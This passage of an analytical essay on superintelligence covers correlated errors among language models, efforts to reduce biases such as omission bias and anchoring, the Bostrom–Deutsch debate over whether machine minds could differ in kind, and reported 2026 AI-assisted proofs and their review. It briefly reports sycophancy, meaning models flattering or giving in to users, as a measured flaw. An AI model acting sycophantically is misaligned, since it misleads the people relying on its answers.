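If a million copies of a system make errors that are even weakly correlated, most of their votes are redundant. The copies may still be useful for dividing up work or for catching a mistake that only one of them made.

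Different models also share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models with the right answer were often outvoted.

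*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. On one of these, all the models gave the same answer, so the answer key may be wrong.

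Human experts also share errors because they read the same textbooks, but they have different teachers and careers, and one company's update doesn't change them all at once. Shared errors matter most when one copy of a model checks another's work. A reviewer with the same blind spot as the programmer will miss the same bug, however many times an operator repeats the review.

### Testing and removing a bias

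A defender of Sotala's optimism could reply that all these faults come from current training methods. The comparison of Llama versions supports this for omission bias, because two of the three didn't have it. Machines are also far easier to test than people. An experimenter can give a model thousands of matched pairs of questions, each in a fresh conversation, then change the model and run the set again.

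Developers have had some success in reducing sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the failed update, it reported that the model gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself.

Attempts to remove a bias with instructions have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues tested four instructions on omission bias. Asking a model to reason before answering, or to state the relevant moral principle first, reduced the bias on average. Asking it to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reverse situation, made the bias worse. They suggest that a model already leaning towards inaction may use the extra reasoning to defend it. Even the two successful instructions made some models more likely to recommend action in both versions of a dilemma, so part of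 the improvement only replaced one inconsistency with another.

To reduce anchoring, Kraishan asked models to repeat every number in the question before answering. The average anchoring score fell by 0.015, from about 0.16. It fell in all five anchoring scenarios, but the drop was less than a tenth of the bias and could still be due to chance. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports that another remedy, asking for several estimates instead of one, does not reduce bias in every case.

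*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in to users may also make it resist good arguments. Some models are already too stubborn. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models drop a conclusion when they learn of an exception, for example that a bird they assumed could fly is a penguin. In conversations where new information changed the correct answer, GPT-5.1 kept its old answer 43% of the time on one type of problem but only 5% on another. GPT-5-mini did so about 2% of the time or less on both. The difference between the two models suggests that engineers can reduce stubbornness, but they have to measure it together with the tendency to give in.

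With matched questions, an examiner can see that a model has contradicted itself without knowing the right answer. This advantage will matter more as machines improve, because the method could work even on questions that no human can answer. It can't catch an error that is the same in both versions, though, so a constant bias could go unnoticed if nobody could check the answers another way.

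## Whether the difference would be one of degree or of kind

A machine whose answers nobody can check might just be a very fast and careful thinker, or it might have thoughts that no human mind could hold. Speed, memory and steadiness all look like differences of degree. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence would also differ from humans in kind, while the physicist David Deutsch argues that no such difference is possible.

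### Apes, people and new modules

Bostrom compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and wired somewhat differently, yet only humans build telescopes. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he expects the much larger changes possible in machines to have even more profound effects. Brain size alone can't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, since sperm whales, as he also notes, have brains five times as large as ours.

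According to *Superintelligence 5*, he also compares people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Someone who can't recognise faces, for example, gains little from looking at a face for longer. They can still learn to identify a colleague by his beard and his walk, but this is slower and fails if he shaves.

New mental modules, such as the machinery for reading code that Yudkowsky imagined, could also give a machine abilities that people lack. Bostrom thinks modules for engineering and business strategy would bring big advantages, because people must use slow, general-purpose thought for both. A mind with an engineering module might notice a weak joint in a bridge design as easily as we notice that a chair has a broken leg.

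Seeing takes a great deal of computation, even though it feels effortless. Suppose a single glance takes a trillion arithmetic operations. Someone doing one operation a second on paper would need about 32,000 years to work out what was in front of them. Each step would be within their ability, so the visual system does nothing that a person couldn't do in principle, but it makes practical a task that would otherwise take far too long.

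The comparison with vision works best in fields with stable regularities. Objects keep their shape when they move, and the brain's visual system exploits this. Bridges and computer programs have regularities too, and human experts already develop something like a module for their own field. An experienced radiologist, for example, can often spot a tumour at a glance. The comparison fits business strategy less well, because competitors change their behaviour once they notice someone exploiting a pattern.

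The comparison with apes is weaker. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but knew no physics. Much of the gap between chimpanzees and modern people has built up since then, as language and later writing let each generation build on what the last had learned. If the decisive change was becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all, a species may be able to make it only once. A better brain would then still help, but it might not open another gap as large.

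### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained, so he thinks they have already taken the only step that is a difference of kind rather than degree.

Part of David Deutsch's argument is about hardware. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and he thinks brains are universal computers. He concludes that the hardware of minds can differ only in speed and memory, and that people can extend both. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

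He treats special modules the same way. If love or mathematical insight requires a particular part of the brain, that part works by exchanging signals with the rest, and an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. This argument assumes that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Nielsen calls this assumption the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle in *Interesting problems* and discusses it as an unsolved problem.

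The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply that if the obstacle to our understanding is speed or memory, computers can remove it. If it is anything else, Deutsch argues, Rees must be claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch likens to believing in the Greek gods.

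But an explanation could be natural and still require a larger working memory than ours. Deutsch would count that as a shortage of memory, which people can fix by adding hardware. One participant in the discussion accepts that a person whose brain had merged with such hardware could understand anything. That person still couldn't explain it all to their earlier self, just as an adult couldn't explain semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten. Another points out that a person can compute something without understanding it. With enough notebooks and time, someone could follow the rules for calculating an enormous number and have no idea what it meant.

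Patel objected that people already seem to differ in what they can understand. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at a level where they couldn't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch blamed their "software", meaning what they had learned and wanted to learn, and said brain defects could account for only a few cases. He offered little evidence for this, and Patel reasonably thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power than others.

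Deutsch also conceded that there are many problems people couldn't solve within the age of the universe. His claim and Bostrom's could both be true, because Deutsch's is about what people could understand with unlimited time and tools, while Bostrom's is about what they can do in practice.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody could read the whole proof in a lifetime, and proofs of that length used to be hypothetical. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative examined the proof and said they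 were fully confident that it was correct.

Someone who spent a minute on each line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 142 years to read it. A tireless mind a thousand times faster would need 12 days. So far this is just the difference in speed that Deutsch accepts.

People may not have to read the whole proof, because formal code spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. Alpöge sketched the main idea in a few paragraphs. In the letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he traced the idea to an earlier argument by the mathematician Stepanov about a related problem. He also expected others to simplify the proof massively. If he is right, we can infer little about how hard the idea is from the length of this version.

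A proof with no shorter version would be a harder test. Suppose it consists of a million separate cases, each true for its own reason. People could have a computer check them all and study any case they liked, but nobody could keep the whole proof in mind. A mind with a much larger memory could, but it isn't clear that it would understand anything more. Any pattern it noticed across the cases would be a shorter explanation that it could share with people, and without a pattern it would only have more to remember.

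Deutsch's view is hardest to defend for patterns too complicated for a person to consider all at once. In Halford's experiment, academics could only guess when they had to consider five interacting variables together. An explanation with fifty interacting parts might be obvious to a mind that could consider them all together, while a person could check every connection and still not see why the whole works. People often get around such limits by grouping the parts in a better way, but nobody knows whether there are important truths for which no such grouping exists.

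Experts have already accepted one result without fully understanding its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces are mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, having checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the right problem. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. A person reading ten pages a day could finish it in four months, so length can't be the main obstacle to understanding it. The physicists had also had only a few weeks to study it.

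People can even end up studying a different argument from the one that was formally checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked Lean version didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. Someone who worked through the written proof would still not have learned why the Lean proof works.

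### Limits that bind any mind

Some problems would remain hard for a mind of any design. Suppose that a search takes $2^n$ steps for $n$ elements, so that each added element doubles the work. A mind that is $k$ times faster can handle $m$ more elements in the same time, where

$$2^{\,n+m} = k \cdot 2^{n}, \qquad m = \log_2 k$$

This is why a machine with a million times more computing power could handle only about 20 more true-or-false facts. A billionfold speed-up would add about 30, and even Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", at 10²⁹ times the speed of a brain, would add only 96.

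Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way. If errors double every $\tau$ days, a forecast that starts with an error of $\delta$ reaches the largest tolerable error, $\Delta$, after

$$T = \tau \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. With an initial error of 0.1 degrees, it stays useful for 10 days. Measurements a million times more precise would extend that to about 50 days. The gain in the real atmosphere would be smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster. Better reasoning can't make up for the missing precision, since the information isn't in the data.

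A clever forecaster could choose an easier question. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but it is easy to predict that July will be warmer than January. A machine could also try to control a system it can't predict, by correcting small errors before they grow.

### Ways around exhaustive search

Intelligence often consists of avoiding a search rather than doing it faster. The travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch gave as an example of a problem that can be too large to solve, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need about two years. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that builds up the answer from shorter journeys and takes roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps. For 20 cities that is about 400 million steps,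 which would take less than a second at the same rate.

The Held–Karp method still takes at least twice as long for each added city. But real maps are often easier than the worst case, and programs that exploit this have found the shortest trips through tens of thousands of places. The formula for $m$ therefore gives the limit for one method on the hardest cases. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have to use that method or would often meet such cases.

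In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed a much more general way around exhaustive search. Their claims concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition involves three variables, such as "Ana comes to the party, or Ben does, or Carl stays at home". Researchers had long known methods faster than trying all $2^n$ combinations, but the time these methods needed still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

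Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) claims to refute the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. For a hypothetical method that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, the exponent for 10,000 variables is 100. A machine a million times faster could handle an exponent of about 120 in the same time, which would allow 14,400 variables, a gain of 4,400 instead of 20.

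The claimed method has no such practical benefit. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every combination only when a problem has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Both companies have checked their proofs in Lean. According to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review, which had not reached a verdict by early November.

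AI systems have also reportedly proved new limits on computation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some easily stated formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Three separately written programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The next day OpenAI claimed to have found the best possible growth rate for multiplying matrices, with the work for $n \times n$ matrices proportional to about $n^{2.25}$. If that is right, matrices ten times as wide need about 180 times as many operations, and no intelligence can find a method with a lower growth rate.

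### Whether there is one scale to exceed

The word "superintelligence" suggests a scale on which machines rank above people. The best-known objection is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is meaningless to call something "smarter than humans". A squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns beats most people at that task. In the same year the AI researcher François Chollet argued, in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings.

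A single number can be a misleading measure of the difference. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person thinking ten times as fast would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten.

Comparing two minds doesn't always require a single number, however. If $x_i$ is a machine's score on ability $i$ and $y_i$ is the best human score, the machine is ahead without any weighting when

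$$x_i > y_i \quad \text{for every relevant ability } i$$

We can see without a theory of intelligence that an adult is better than a toddler at nearly everything we care about. Wolpert's theorem, that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, does not rule out a machine that surpasses adults in the same way, because the relevant abilities concern only the patterns in our world.

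The objection still matters when estimating how likely such a machine is. If a system had a 90% chance of beating people at each of 20 abilities, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 12% chance of beating them at all 20. Machine abilities aren't independent, and developers can work on the weakest ones or combine several specialised programs. But a system might exceed people at almost everything for years and still depend on them for the rest.

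### Uneven skill in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had this kind of uneven profile when the company released it in September 2026.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics problems with known answers | 97.6% |
| Epoch AI's open Erdős problems | problems that no one had solved | 2 of 68 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | working out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 62.7% |

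*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, which owns FrontierMath, declared the tier saturated after Astra also solved the last of its problems that no AI had solved. Epoch also gave Astra a fixed budget to attempt 68 of the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Astra solved two of the 68, all of which no person had solved. The drop from 97.6% shows how much easier it is to solve a problem when somebody has already established that it has an answer within reach.

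ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of a weakness, because people can solve all of its environments. But the result depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup that the foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the context window. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how the system keeps track of what it has seen and tried, not from an inability to work out the rules.

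On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time each.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable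 but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it fails on.

The quality of the writing also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work. A model can evidently find a correct proof without being able to explain it well.

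### New reasoning or known reasoning at scale

Much of this work extends methods people had already developed. According to Scientific American, mathematicians found that two of the most exciting of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s. On his account, completing the proof took more labour of the same kind, which fast machines and many copies can supply.

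The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Alpöge says he brought together two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. One step, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians, was to chain together about √X transformations to handle a sum of length X. In his account, that choice was surprising but the line of argument was recognisable. He works for the company that makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he is one of the few people who saw how the proof came about.

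In Anthropic's work on 3-SAT, an internal Claude model found the core of a method that refuted a 27-year-old hypothesis, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. At Steinhardt's estimate of 500 tokens a minute for human thought, a person would need about 470 hours to think that much, or less than three months of working days. Tokens are a crude measure of thought, the count may leave out failed attempts, and many researchers believed the hypothesis and so had little reason to look for a refutation. Even so, the model probably didn't succeed only by thinking faster. It may have known more of the relevant mathematics than any one specialist, or been better at guessing which approach would work.

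There are also signs of new general methods. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers in any number of dimensions. The framework could let AI systems solve families of problems that had seemed unrelated. That would be new mathematics, but people invent new mathematics too, and mathematicians may be able to learn this framework as they learned earlier ones.

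None of these proofs could easily reveal a kind of thought inaccessible to people. A proof in Lean consists of small steps that follow rules people wrote, so a patient reader could follow any one of them. The proof doesn't show how the machine chose those steps. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have preferred the refutation to come from a human who could explain their thought process, because the route to a solution is often more valuable than the solution. He thought access to the model would be the closest substitute, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the models that found these proofs.
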